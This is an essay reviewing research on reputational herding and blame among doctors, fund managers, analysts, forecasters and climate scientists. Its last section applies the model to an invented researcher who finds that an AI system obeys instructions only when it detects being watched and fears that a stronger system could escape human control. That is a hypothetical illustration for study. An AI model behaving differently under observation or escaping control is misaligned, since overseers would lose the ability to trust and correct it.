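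This resembles sharing the blame, with a machine in place of the colleague, but it has two possible explanations. Jurors may have reasoned, as the theory requires, that an abnormality the system also missed must have been hard to see, so missing it is weak evidence about the radiologist's skill. Or they may have blamed the radiologist for ignoring a warning, which is a judgement of conduct and would apply equally to a radiologist known to be excellent.

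People can judge an expert's conduct differently even when the error is the same. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a study in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who used AI and made a mistake. Nearly 75 per cent thought a radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 per cent for one who read it twice. The second reading did not improve the diagnosis, but it seems to have persuaded some jurors that the radiologist had taken care.

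People may even assign blame for pure luck. In *Why Blame?* (2013), Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini had one participant choose between a lottery and a safe payment for another participant. The recipient kept the proceeds and then divided a sum of money between the chooser and a third person. How much recipients gave the chooser depended on how the lottery came out, even when the chooser had taken the safe payment. The chooser could not control the lottery and had no special knowledge of it, so the outcome was no evidence of ability. Gurdal and colleagues suggest that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where they delegate decisions to experts and a bad result often does reflect on the expert.

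Fear of blame and fear of looking incompetent may both lead an expert to make the conventional choice, so the choice alone does not reveal the motive. The motives differ when an unusual choice succeeds. A doctor whose unusual treatment cures the patient has nothing to fear from a malpractice jury, but a hospital deciding whether to promote that doctor might still wonder whether the cure was due to skill or luck. That doubt is behind Keynes's remark about succeeding unconventionally. The malpractice experiments cannot test for it because all their cases end with a doctor's mistake or an injured patient.

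## Career records of analysts, fund managers and forecasters

Employers in finance see successes as well as failures, whereas malpractice juries judge only failures. Databases record what fund managers buy, what analysts forecast, how those decisions and forecasts turned out, and who kept their job. Researchers can use these records to measure the penalty for standing apart, the conformity that the penalty should cause, or both. Unlike the experiments, the records do not show what private evidence each person had.

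### Fund managers who lose their jobs

The most detailed of these studies, Chevalier and Ellison's *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), measures both the penalty and the behaviour. It followed 453 people who each ran an American share fund alone at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. Many appeared in more than one year, which gave 1,320 records. In 242 of them, the manager had left the fund or the fund had disappeared by the next January. In 38 of these cases the manager went on to manage more money. Chevalier and Ellison call the other 204 cases, in which the manager either managed less or vanished from the database, terminations. Some of these managers no doubt left by choice, but few can have retired, since only four of the 98 who vanished were over 60.

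Bad results raised the chance of termination most for young managers. The average chance was 15.5 per cent a year. A return ten percentage points worse than normal raised it by about 7 percentage points for a manager of 44, the average age, and by 14 for a manager ten years younger. One would expect this difference if employers were still forming their opinion of the younger manager.

Chevalier and Ellison then asked whether managers with unusual portfolios were more likely to lose their jobs than other managers with the same return. One of their measures compares a fund's holdings in ten industries with the average for similar funds. A fund with 14 percentage points more than its peers in technology and 14 points less in utilities would score 0.20, which is about average. Gaps of 22 points would give a score of 0.31, one standard deviation higher. Two other measures show how far a fund departs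 from the norm in its stock-specific risk and in its tendency to move with the market.

The table shows how many percentage points one extra standard deviation of unconventionality added to the chance of termination, beyond the effect of the return. Asterisks mark statistically significant estimates.

| Manager | Unusual industry mix | Unusual stock-specific risk | Unusual exposure to the market |
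|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, trailed the market | +4.5* | +5.5* | +3.2 |
| Aged 35, beat the market | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
| Aged 45, trailed the market | +2.7* | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Aged 45, beat the market | +0.4 | −2.2 | −1.9 |

Young fund managers who failed unconventionally clearly fared worse than those who failed conventionally. Chevalier and Ellison call an unusual industry mix a "lose-lose proposition" for the young, because they estimate a penalty even for those who beat the market. But that estimate is too imprecise to rule out the possibility that they faced none.

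Even at face value, this evidence does not support Keynes's claim that failing conventionally is better for a reputation than succeeding unconventionally. Among managers under 45, each percentage point by which a fund trailed the market added about 1.7 points to the chance of termination, while each point by which it beat the market removed only about 0.3. A conventional young manager who trailed by five points was about 8.6 points more likely to lose the job than one who matched the market. An unconventional 35-year-old who beat the market by five points was only about 0.4 points more likely to lose it, because being unconventional added 2.0 points and beating the market removed 1.6. This comparison is rough because it combines two separate sets of estimates, but the gap is wide. On these figures, Keynes's ranking would hold only if both managers had finished within about one percentage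 point of the market.

The penalty may also have little to do with ability. A company that sells a growth fund has more or less promised investors a style of management, and they may be upset if the manager departs from it. Chevalier and Ellison give the example of Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In 1995 Magellan beat 80 per cent of growth funds, but the press criticised Vinik for buying so many technology shares. In 1996 he moved into cash and bonds, trailed the market by six percentage points and left, despite an outstanding overall record.

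Fund companies may replace managers mainly to reassure customers. Investors usually withdraw money after a bad year, and Chevalier and Ellison estimate that replacing the manager cuts this outflow by about half. Whether the employer or the customers disapprove makes no difference to a manager who wants to keep the job, but it matters to the theory, because a company that dismisses someone to please customers may not have changed its own opinion of that person's skill.

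The study also does not measure whether a failure was shared. A fund with an ordinary industry mix can trail the market because its manager chose the wrong companies, while similar funds do well. So the figures measure the penalty for looking different and failing, which is close to, but not the same as, the penalty for being wrong alone.

Younger managers did behave more conventionally. A manager ten years younger than average had an industry mix about 11 per cent closer to the norm, and the gaps on the other two measures were similar. Terminations alone cannot explain this, because removing the bolder young managers would leave a more conventional group of older ones. But the cause may be that younger managers had fewer ideas of their own, or less freedom to act on them. Even combined with the year and the fund's size and type, age explains no more than a tenth of the variation in how unconventional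 portfolios were.

Managers in danger of dismissal are not always cautious. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking*, which also uses a large sample of mutual fund managers, finds that, other things being equal, managers stay closer to their peers when their jobs are less secure. But managers who are far ahead of their peers or far behind them take more risk relative to those peers. A manager who expects to be dismissed anyway has little to lose by taking more risk.

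### Analysts who differ from the consensus

Security analysts work for brokerage houses and forecast the profits of the companies they follow, and the average of their forecasts for a company is called the consensus. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) linked these forecasts to what happened to the analysts' jobs. They found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Inexperienced analysts were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus, when accuracy was the same.

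Suppose the consensus is that a company will earn £1.05 a share, and it earns £1.10. An analyst who forecast £1.05 and one who forecast £1.15 are both wrong by 5p. If both are beginners, the second analyst's career is at greater risk, even though that analyst was right that the consensus was too low. Since the two were equally accurate, the extra risk comes from departing from the consensus. This comparison does not test Keynes's claim that an accurate dissenter would do worse than an inaccurate conformist.

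Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often. By publishing late, beginners arrange to be B instead of A in Scharfstein and Stein's model, so they can see what others think and avoid the risk of committing to a view first.

Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. This was especially true of analysts covering companies whose shares their own employer was helping to sell. Brokerage houses earn money when people buy shares, so they have a commercial reason to prefer optimistic forecasts. Some of the apparent penalty for disagreeing with the consensus may therefore be a penalty for pessimism.

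Beginners may also be cautious for reasons other than fear. An honest analyst who knows little beyond what everyone knows will forecast something close to the consensus, and many beginners are probably in that position. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had more experience, a better record of accuracy and a larger employer, and less likely if they covered many industries. Bold forecasts were also more accurate than those that stayed near the consensus.

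*Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) finds that analysts herd strongly after they change employers. They still know the companies they cover, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for their herding than it is for beginners. A new employer, however, has not yet formed its own view of the analyst. The study suggests that unfamiliar surroundings may be the cause, and it finds no significant overall effect on accuracy.

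Some beginners become bolder instead. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, treat the profession as a contest for places in "All-star" rankings and for standing within the firm. In data from 1991 to 2007, analysts who were behind partway through the contest were more likely than those ahead to make their forecasts bolder, and the effect was stronger among the inexperienced. The same analyst may thus stay close to the consensus early in the year and depart from it later after falling behind.

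### A defensible choice that failed

Career records seldom show whether a failed decision was good when the expert made it. Sport offers clearer cases because people can calculate the odds. In American football, a team has four attempts to move the ball ten yards. If the first three fall short, the coach usually has the team kick the ball away so the opponents start further back.

In November 2009 Bill Belichick's New England Patriots led the Indianapolis Colts by six points with just over two minutes left. They were on their own side of the field and needed about two yards to keep the ball. Belichick told them to use their fourth attempt to gain those yards instead of kicking. They failed, and the Colts scored the winning touchdown. Marron (2009), in *Bill Belichick and John Maynard Keynes*, quotes the economist Steven Levitt's prediction that this would be among the most criticised decisions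 any coach had made. Yet several analysts calculated that Belichick had given the team its best chance of winning. If the Patriots had kicked and then lost, critics would probably have mostly blamed the defence.

Another economist, David Romer, had already found that professional coaches kick too often on fourth down. Fear of this kind of criticism may be one reason, though coaches may also misjudge the odds. Belichick had won three championships with the Patriots, and he kept his job. A first-season coach would have taken a bigger personal risk with the same decision.

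### Forecasters and newsletter writers

Most studies of economic forecasters have no data on careers and measure only behaviour. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that older and more established forecasters were further from the consensus, as in the fund industry. The data were the forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation that *Business Week* printed at the end of each year, covering 118 economists and 15 computer models between 1971 and 1992 (*The Numbers Game*, University of Chicago Magazine, 1996). For every ten years of experience, a forecaster moved another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus on economic growth, which was often only 2 or 3 per cent.

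These bolder forecasts were less accurate, the opposite of what Clement and Tse found for analysts. If the older economists had been bolder because they knew more, their forecasts should have improved. Lamont suspected that they wanted publicity. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers, while 11 who founded firms named after themselves became much more radical. Lamont concluded that good predictions help a forecaster more than bad ones hurt. That would contradict Keynes's view that failing alone harms a reputation, at least for people who sell their own forecasts. But Lamont inferred this from how forecasters behaved and didn't measure how much their mistakes hurt them.

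*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated the analysis with survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and did not find the pattern. It traced the contradictory results to a difference in how the two surveys work. One obvious difference is that the Philadelphia survey does not publish forecasts under the forecasters' names, so they get no publicity for a startling forecast or blame for a bad one. If this explains the conflicting results, concern for reputation was making the forecasts in *Business Week* differ more from one another.

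Investment newsletters provide a more direct test of Scharfstein and Stein's model. *Herding among Investment Newsletters* (Graham, 1999) studied when newsletter writers follow the recommendations of Value Line, a widely read investment survey. They were more likely to do so if their own reputation was high, their ability was low, or the private information of different writers was highly correlated. The model predicts the last result, because correlated errors allow experts to share the blame. The study measured only the writers' behaviour, not whether subscribers were more forgiving of those who had been wrong along with Value Line.

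Well-regarded newsletter writers conform, while experienced fund managers and forecasters do not. These findings are compatible because someone can have a high reputation without a long record. Clients may think very highly of a newcomer after two good years, and one mistake made alone could undo that. A veteran with 20 years of middling results has little to lose by disagreeing, because one more result will hardly change anyone's opinion.

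### Why similar forecasts are not proof of herding

Analysts may make similar forecasts only because they read the same company accounts, which Bikhchandani and Sharma call spurious herding. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008) also do not count such clustering as herding in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*. Analysts who do follow one another may just be learning from each other's forecasts.

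Nobody can observe what an analyst privately believed, but *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) gives a way to detect forecasts that differ from that belief. The method assumes that an honest forecast will turn out too high about as often as too low, whether it is above or below the consensus.

Suppose the consensus earnings forecast for a company is £1.00 a share and an analyst's private evidence points to £1.10. Actual earnings are normally distributed around that second figure, with a standard deviation of 10p.

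| Forecast the analyst publishes | Chance that earnings fall below it | What the analyst has done |
|---|---|---|
| £1.04 | 27% | Moved towards the consensus |
| £1.10 | 50% | Reported honestly |
| £1.16 | 73% | Exaggerated the difference |

A researcher sees only the consensus, the forecast and the actual earnings, but with thousands of forecasts this is enough to test for herding. The researcher counts how often forecasts above the consensus prove too high and how often forecasts below it prove too low, then averages the two shares. An average below one half indicates herding, while one above it indicates anti-herding, which means that analysts differ from the consensus by more than their evidence warrants.

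Taking the average keeps surprises that affect everyone from biasing the test. Suppose an unexpected recession lowers all earnings by 5p. Honest forecasts above the consensus will then be too high 69 per cent of the time, which on its own would look like exaggeration. But honest forecasts below the consensus will be too low only 31 per cent of the time, so the average is still 50 per cent. General optimism among analysts cancels out in the same way. Shared information doesn't bias the test either, because the test doesn't measure how close together the forecasts are. If every analyst honestly forecasts between £1.08 and £1.12, the forecasts will cluster but still pass the test.

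Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd, meaning that their forecasts moved away from the consensus in the direction of their private information, but further than that information justified. Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues (2008) applied the same test to German analysts in *Do German security analysts herd?* and found the same result.

These findings are consistent with Hong and colleagues' evidence about beginners. If beginners exaggerate a 10p difference from the consensus to 12p and veterans exaggerate it to 16p, the beginners will be closer to the consensus even though nobody is hiding anything. But Bernhardt and colleagues undermine the inference that beginners differ less because they suppress what they know. On their evidence, the typical analyst who privately disagrees with the consensus makes that disagreement public.

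The test shows that analysts exaggerate but not why. They may want to look able or win a ranking, or they may sincerely overrate their own research. Simple mistakes would have the same effect. If an analyst has no private evidence and a faulty spreadsheet produces £1.06, there is no reason to differ from £1.00, and the forecast will usually turn out too high. *Do Macro-Forecasters Herd?* (Clements, 2017) shows more generally that even when nobody herds, the results of herding tests depend on whether forecasters differ because of private information or because of noise.

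*Do Financial Analysts Herd?*, a newer study, points the other way. It builds on a theoretical result that Kim and Shim published in 2019. If analysts want their forecasts to be close to one another, the forecasts should bunch more tightly as more analysts cover a company, and if analysts want to stand out, the forecasts should spread. Using a natural experiment in a large database of earnings forecasts, the study found strong evidence of an incentive to herd. The two results could both be right, because analysts who overrate their own research might forecast too boldly on average and still draw closer together as their number grows. Field data do not yet settle whether analysts on balance hide private evidence or exaggerate it.

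Forecasters may agree because they influence one another or because they have the same information, and the cleanest way to separate the two is to control what they can see. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* did this by randomly restricting the information available to some people forecasting company earnings. When people couldn't see others' forecasts, the group average was more accurate because it included more private information. The study shows that seeing other people's views can suppress useful evidence, but the reason may be an informational cascade rather than concern for reputation.

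### Waiting to fail together

Experts can also share blame by choosing when to admit a failure. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev (2014), in *Investment, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd*, model managers who each run a project and privately know how well it is going. Outsiders see only when a manager gives up. Able managers tend to have better projects and keep them going longer, so giving up early suggests low ability. Managers with failing projects therefore continue them for longer than is best.

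Then an event such as a freeze in lending forces some projects to close, whatever their managers' ability. Suppose half of all managers are able, but in an ordinary month only one in ten of those who close a project is able. The freeze forces 10 in every 100 managers to close their projects, five of them able. If five less able managers also use the freeze to close failing projects, able managers will account for 5 of the 15 closures. Outsiders who cannot tell which projects the freeze really hit will give all 15 managers a reputation of 0.33, compared with 0.10 in an ordinary month. If 15 less able managers join in instead of five, the figure drops to 0.20, so the freeze protects reputations less as more managers use it to hide their failures.

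Managers who expect such a shock have a further reason to delay closing failing projects until it comes. In the meantime these projects, which Grenadier and colleagues call the "living dead", pile up. The shock then sets off many more closures than it made necessary, and outsiders may blame all of them on the damage it did.

This protection requires only that the shock hits able and less able managers alike and that outsiders cannot check whom it hit, whereas Scharfstein and Stein's model requires able managers to make the same errors of judgement. The theory is hard to test because researchers cannot check whom the shock hit either. A burst of closures after a credit freeze could mean that managers had been hiding failures, or just that companies could no longer borrow. Closures among companies that never needed to borrow would be much better evidence of hidden failures, especially if those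 companies had been losing money for some time before the freeze.

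## What happens to scientists who warn in public

Fund managers and forecasters get their results within a year or so, and outsiders can compare those results with everyone else's. A scientist who warns of a distant danger may wait decades to find out whether it was real, and colleagues, funding agencies and the public will have formed an opinion of the scientist long before then. Most of the evidence on how this affects what scientists say comes from climate research, where published projections go back to the 1970s and some are now old enough to check.

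### Hansen on scientific reticence

In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the NASA climate scientist James Hansen argued that pressure to be conservative was keeping scientists from telling the public how far the sea might rise. The idea came to him in court, during a lawsuit by carmakers against California's air regulator. Hansen had said that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. The carmakers' lawyer told him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed. Hansen could not, although he had sensed deep concern in his conversations and emails with scientists in the field.

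In 1978 John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could cause the West Antarctic ice sheet to disintegrate and raise sea level by several metres. James Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called the warning alarmist as more authoritative than Mercer, and he believed that those who played down the danger also did better at winning research money. He called this the "John Mercer effect". After Hansen published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuel use, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group and criticised the paper publicly.

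In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a dissenter's reputation falls as soon as the disagreement is known and recovers only if the outcome proves the dissenter right. If Hansen was correct about Mercer, scientists who warn of slow dangers lose reputation at once and may not live to regain it.

But Hansen conceded that these matters were subjective and that he could not see how to prove his case. The Department of Energy may have thought the 1981 paper was wrong. Other glaciologists may have kept quiet because they found the evidence for a large rise too weak. Hansen's illustration assumed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade, though he admitted that he could not prove the doubling time. These assumptions give a rise of about 5 metres by the end of the century. Half of it would come in the final decade and only 3 cm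 in the first 20 years, so early measurements can hardly test the forecast.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Six years later, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues looked for signs of such caution in the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body whose reports summarise climate research. They used several earlier comparisons of projections with outcomes. The IPCC's 2001 report had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice had also shrunk much faster than the models projected. Temperatures had mostly matched the projections. The main overestimates were in the IPCC's first report, from 1990, which projected too much warming and sea-level rise.

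Brysse and colleagues proposed that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", because they demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. For scientists to err in this direction, exaggerating a danger has to be worse for them than understating it. A general fear of being wrong would alone make them equally wary of projecting too much and too little. Reputational herding can explain why experts stay close to their colleagues' estimates, but not why those estimates are too low.

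One case suggests that scientists who warn in public can be attacked when the harm they warned of does not occur. In January 1992 NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic, and in February they warned that an ozone hole like Antarctica's could open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, the necessary clouds did not form, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another federal agency spoke of "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said that the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". The chemistry behind the warning was sound, and in 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, an Arctic hole did open. Like the football critics who attacked Belichick, NASA's critics judged a reasonable decision by its result.

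Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable attack on scientists for not being dramatic enough. Scientists have criticised the IPCC for understatement, though, and one of their main targets is the article's other case, the sea-level projection in the IPCC's 2007 report. Before that report, new observations showed parts of West Antarctica changing much faster than the ice-sheet models could reproduce. The IPCC could have used the models anyway with a warning, published several rough estimates, or presented its figure as a probable lower bound. Instead, it left out any future acceleration of the ice and projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. Richard Alley, a lead author, explained at the time that "we dug our heels in" because "we don't know enough to give an answer".

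The authors may have been acting conscientiously. Several later told interviewers that this was the best judgement they could make on the evidence they had. But leaving a process out of a sum has the same effect as assuming it contributes nothing, so the total came out low whatever their motives.

Two interviews offer more direct evidence about reputation. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought each report had underplayed the more extreme possibilities. He said some of the caution arose because the fossil fuel industry had vilified Ben Santer after he led the chapter that attributed global warming to human activity.

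Political attacks cannot be the whole explanation, because Brysse and colleagues found the same resistance to dramatic claims where no industry or party had anything at stake. In the 1980s many geologists were reluctant to accept that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because the idea seemed too sensational. Brysse and colleagues conclude that outside attacks push scientists in a direction their own values already favour. This weakens the case for a reputational motive, because a geologist who sincerely finds a giant meteorite implausible is not hiding anything.

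### Later comparisons with outcomes

More recent checks show a less one-sided record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, the oldest from 1970, with observed temperatures. Ten matched, including all three from IPCC reports, while four projected too much warming and three too little. Some of the errors came from wrong guesses about future emissions rather than from faulty climate science. When the paper corrected for this, 14 of the 17 matched, two overstated how strongly temperature responds, and one understated it. The sample is small, and several projections come from the same papers, but it gives no sign that scientists played down the warming.

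The record on sea level is more mixed. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a 2025 comparison by Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and others. In 1996 an IPCC report projected that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and it rose by 9 cm. But the report underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated other contributions by about 1 cm. Slangen and colleagues (2022) found that the IPCC's 2013 projections agreed closely with observations for 2007 to 2018.

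So scientists did understate the risk from the ice sheets, as Hansen complained, but they did not understate climate projections in general. A general dislike of drama would probably have led them to understate the warming too. Ignorance is a simpler explanation for the ice sheets. Little was known in 1996 about how warm seawater can destabilise Antarctic ice from below, so scientists could have missed the danger without suppressing it. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the 2007 report, because the scientists who wrote it had seen the ice speeding up.

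In *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*, Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018) collected 74 studies and found that, for high emissions, most of the studies' upper estimates were above the IPCC's. They thought that a report needing the agreement of many authors might lean towards caution, but they also gave more mundane reasons. In 2013 the IPCC published a "likely" range of 0.52 to 0.98 metres for high emissions, which leaves about a one in six chance of a larger rise. Many other studies gave an upper estimate with only a one in 20 chance of being exceeded. If the IPCC's uncertainty followed a normal distribution, its own figure at that level would have been about 1.15 metres. Some of the gap therefore arises because the IPCC and other studies used different probability levels for their upper estimates.

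Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa found a shift in the opposite direction in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (2026). They used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC reports and newspapers. The IPCC's summaries for policymakers emphasised the more severe end of the ranges in its technical summaries, and newspapers emphasised it even more. Brysse and colleagues had used Roger Pielke Jr.'s 2008 comparison of forecasts with outcomes. Pielke argues in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* (2026) that the new findings refute both Hansen and the idea of least drama.

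That goes too far, because the study compares two texts with each other, not with the climate. According to Pielke, the shift was largest in the 2007 report. A summary of that report could stress the top of the range for sea-level rise, 59 cm, and still understate the danger, because the range left out the acceleration of the ice. The finding is some evidence against a general reluctance to sound dramatic, which should be strongest in the summary, since politicians and journalists read it. But governments help write the summary, so its emphasis doesn't show what scientists alone would have chosen.

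### What the public thinks of scientists who take a position

Scientists who speak out may worry about losing the public's trust as well as their colleagues' respect. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether advocacy affects public trust in an experiment with more than 1,200 American adults. Participants read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him, which varied in their degree of advocacy, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust?*

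Five of the six posts did no harm to Wilson's credibility or his colleagues', according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), a press release about the study. The exception was a post calling for more nuclear power plants. A post calling for limits on emissions from coal plants did no measurable damage, so participants may have been reacting to the particular policy rather than to a scientist recommending one. In the same press release, the climate scientist Simon Donner warns that nobody should take the result as a "green light" to speak without thinking about the repercussions.

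Outspoken scientists also have support outside the United States. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed almost 72,000 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025) and found that in most countries a majority trusted scientists and wanted them to be more involved in society and policymaking. But it is easier to approve of this in general than to trust a scientist whose warning is unwelcome.

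Taking sides in party politics is riskier. In online experiments, about 3,700 Americans and 135 journalists rated invented academics whose social media posts leaned left, leaned right or stayed neutral. They found the neutral academics most credible, and credibility fell further as the political posts became stronger. Scientists seem to know this, since the 128 who answered a related survey broadly agreed that it is best to avoid political statements outside one's expertise. A scientist whose warning has become a partisan issue may therefore lose credibility with half the audience for reasons unrelated to competence.

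None of these participants learned whether the scientist was right. The experiments test whether speaking out harms a scientist's reputation, whereas Keynes was concerned with how people judge an expert once the outcome is known. The participants were also members of the public, who do not review a scientist's papers or grant applications.

### How scientists judge colleagues who were wrong

Psychologists have studied the reputations of scientists whose findings fail to replicate, meaning that someone repeats the experiment and does not get the same result. For *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016), Ebersole, Axt and Nosek asked 4,786 American adults to rate a fictional researcher who had published an interesting result, and then to rate the researcher again after various later events. The table shows how much the ratings of the researcher's ability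 and ethics changed, in standard deviations.

| Later event | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher replicates the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| The researcher fails to replicate it and publishes the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| The researcher fails to replicate it and dismisses the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| The researcher moves on without checking the result | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Researchers who published evidence of their own mistake gained as much in perceived ability as those who were proved right. When someone else failed to replicate a result, the researcher's ratings fell slightly to moderately, but they rose if the researcher accepted that the result might be wrong or investigated why the replication failed. A separate sample of 313 psychology researchers, which was not representative of the profession, gave similar answers.

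This is encouraging for anyone who fears that one mistake will ruin a career. But the researcher in the story had made an ordinary error in a journal and could correct it with another experiment. A scientist whose false alarm has frightened the public or cost money cannot correct it so quietly. The survey also did not vary whether other scientists had made the same mistake, so it cannot show whether sharing the blame protects a scientist's reputation.

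Ebersole and colleagues also described to researchers one scientist with boring but certain results and another with exciting but uncertain results. Most considered the first the better scientist, yet they thought the second more likely to get a job and keep it. If they are right about hiring, career concerns could encourage dramatic claims, as climate sceptics have long alleged. Hansen's experience with the Department of Energy suggests that career concerns could instead discourage such claims. Novelty may well help a scientist publish while alarm makes it harder to win funders' trust, and no study cited here compares the two effects.

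Scientists may also expect harsher treatment than they would get. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine a failed replication. Some imagined the finding was their own and predicted how other scientists would judge them. The rest imagined it was someone else's and reported how they would judge that person. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst reputation, predictions averaged 2.87 and judgements averaged 2.24. Scientists who admitted the error got milder judgements (2.09) than those who did not (2.38).

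Fetterman and Sassenberg concluded that scientists overestimate the damage. Their respondents may instead have overestimated their own generosity, because it is easy to promise to be fair to an imaginary colleague. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* (2022) cites the survey by Ebersole and colleagues as evidence that the fears may be well founded. Either way, scientists decide whether to speak based on the penalty they expect, so an exaggerated fear could silence them as effectively as a well-founded one.

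### Telling fear from scientific caution

Even a scientist who doesn't care about reputation might stay silent. By convention, researchers announce an effect only when chance alone would rarely produce data like theirs, often less than 5 per cent of the time. Brysse and colleagues point out that this convention guards against false alarms more strictly than against missed dangers. A scientist who follows it will not warn of a disaster that has a 30 per cent chance of happening.

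Asking scientists anonymously can separate these two motives, as a secret ballot would have done for Claire and the copper mine. A scientist who is merely strict should give the same answer as in public, while one who fears the consequences of speaking should give a more alarming answer when nobody can trace it.

Comparing scientists' public statements with their anonymous ones can reveal fear only if both settings use the same question. Suppose a glaciologist privately thinks that an ice sheet has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing. If asked whether science has established that it will collapse, the glaciologist should say no in both settings. If asked for a probability, a careful glaciologist will say 30 per cent both times, while a fearful one might say 10 per cent in public and 30 per cent anonymously. A researcher who compared public silence about what is established with anonymous estimates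 of what is possible would mistake careful scientists for fearful ones.

Hansen's best-known piece of evidence is what participants at a conference in the late 1980s told the journalist Richard Kerr. They said that in a secret ballot most of them would say greenhouse warming was "probably there". They were bothered that Hansen was telling Congress things they were "reluctant to say ourselves". The weakness of this evidence is that someone can think a claim is probably true and still consider it too uncertain for testimony to Congress. Shanklin's remark is better evidence because it compares private best guesses with published ones, but it is one man's impression of what his colleagues believed.

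Surveys differ on whether scientists think the IPCC understates climate change. Garner and colleagues cite one from 2014 in which most sea-level experts expected a rise by 2100 above the IPCC's likely range. ClimateSight's *What if the IPCC is Wrong?* (2009) reports a poll of climate scientists in which 18 per cent thought the IPCC overstated climate change and 17 per cent thought it understated it. The two results are compatible if scientists were more worried than the IPCC about ice sheets in particular. Neither survey compared the same people's public and anonymous answers to the same question, so neither can show that anyone was holding back.

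Even a clear difference between scientists' public and anonymous answers would not show what they were afraid of. Anonymity protects them from political attacks like those on Santer, from losing a grant, and from looking incompetent, but Scharfstein and Stein's model covers only the fear of looking incompetent. The comparison may also miss scientists who keep quiet because of what Shanklin called a "crying wolf principle", under which too many false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. These scientists are protecting the credibility of the whole profession, which an alarming survey could damage even if it were anonymous, so they might hold back in their anonymous answers too.

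## Applying the model to a scientist who might warn about advanced AI

A scientist who believes advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is in much the same position as Hansen's glaciologists. However, Scharfstein and Stein designed their model with company managers in mind, and it only partly fits this case.

### The parts of the model

Diana, an invented researcher, tests new AI systems at a university. She finds that one system follows its instructions when it can detect that researchers are watching, but ignores some instructions when it can't. She concludes that a far more capable system might escape human control. Her private signal is her judgement of what the test results mean for systems that do not exist yet. Nobody else can inspect that judgement, so people have to decide how far to trust it. The results themselves are not really private, because she can publish them and others can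 repeat the tests.

The earlier movers are Diana's peers, especially the well-known ones who have already said how dangerous they think AI is. In the model, B can work out A's signal from A's decision because A had nobody to copy, but Diana learns much less from her peers. Some of them spoke after hearing others, so ten similar opinions may rest on one person's evidence. Others have said nothing, which could mean that they see no danger, that they have never thought about it, or that they share her worry and are waiting for someone else to speak.

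Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that managers' decisions in the model inform both later investors, who are learning about the investment, and employers, who are judging the managers. Diana also has two audiences. Officials and the public mainly need to know whether AI is dangerous, while her peers, her university and her funders also need to know how good a scientist she is. So the people who most need a warning have little influence over her career.

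The later test is the part of the model that fits the scientist's case worst. In the model, the true state becomes public soon after the managers decide, whatever they decide. The truth about advanced AI may take decades to come out, and it may depend on whether people listened to the warning.

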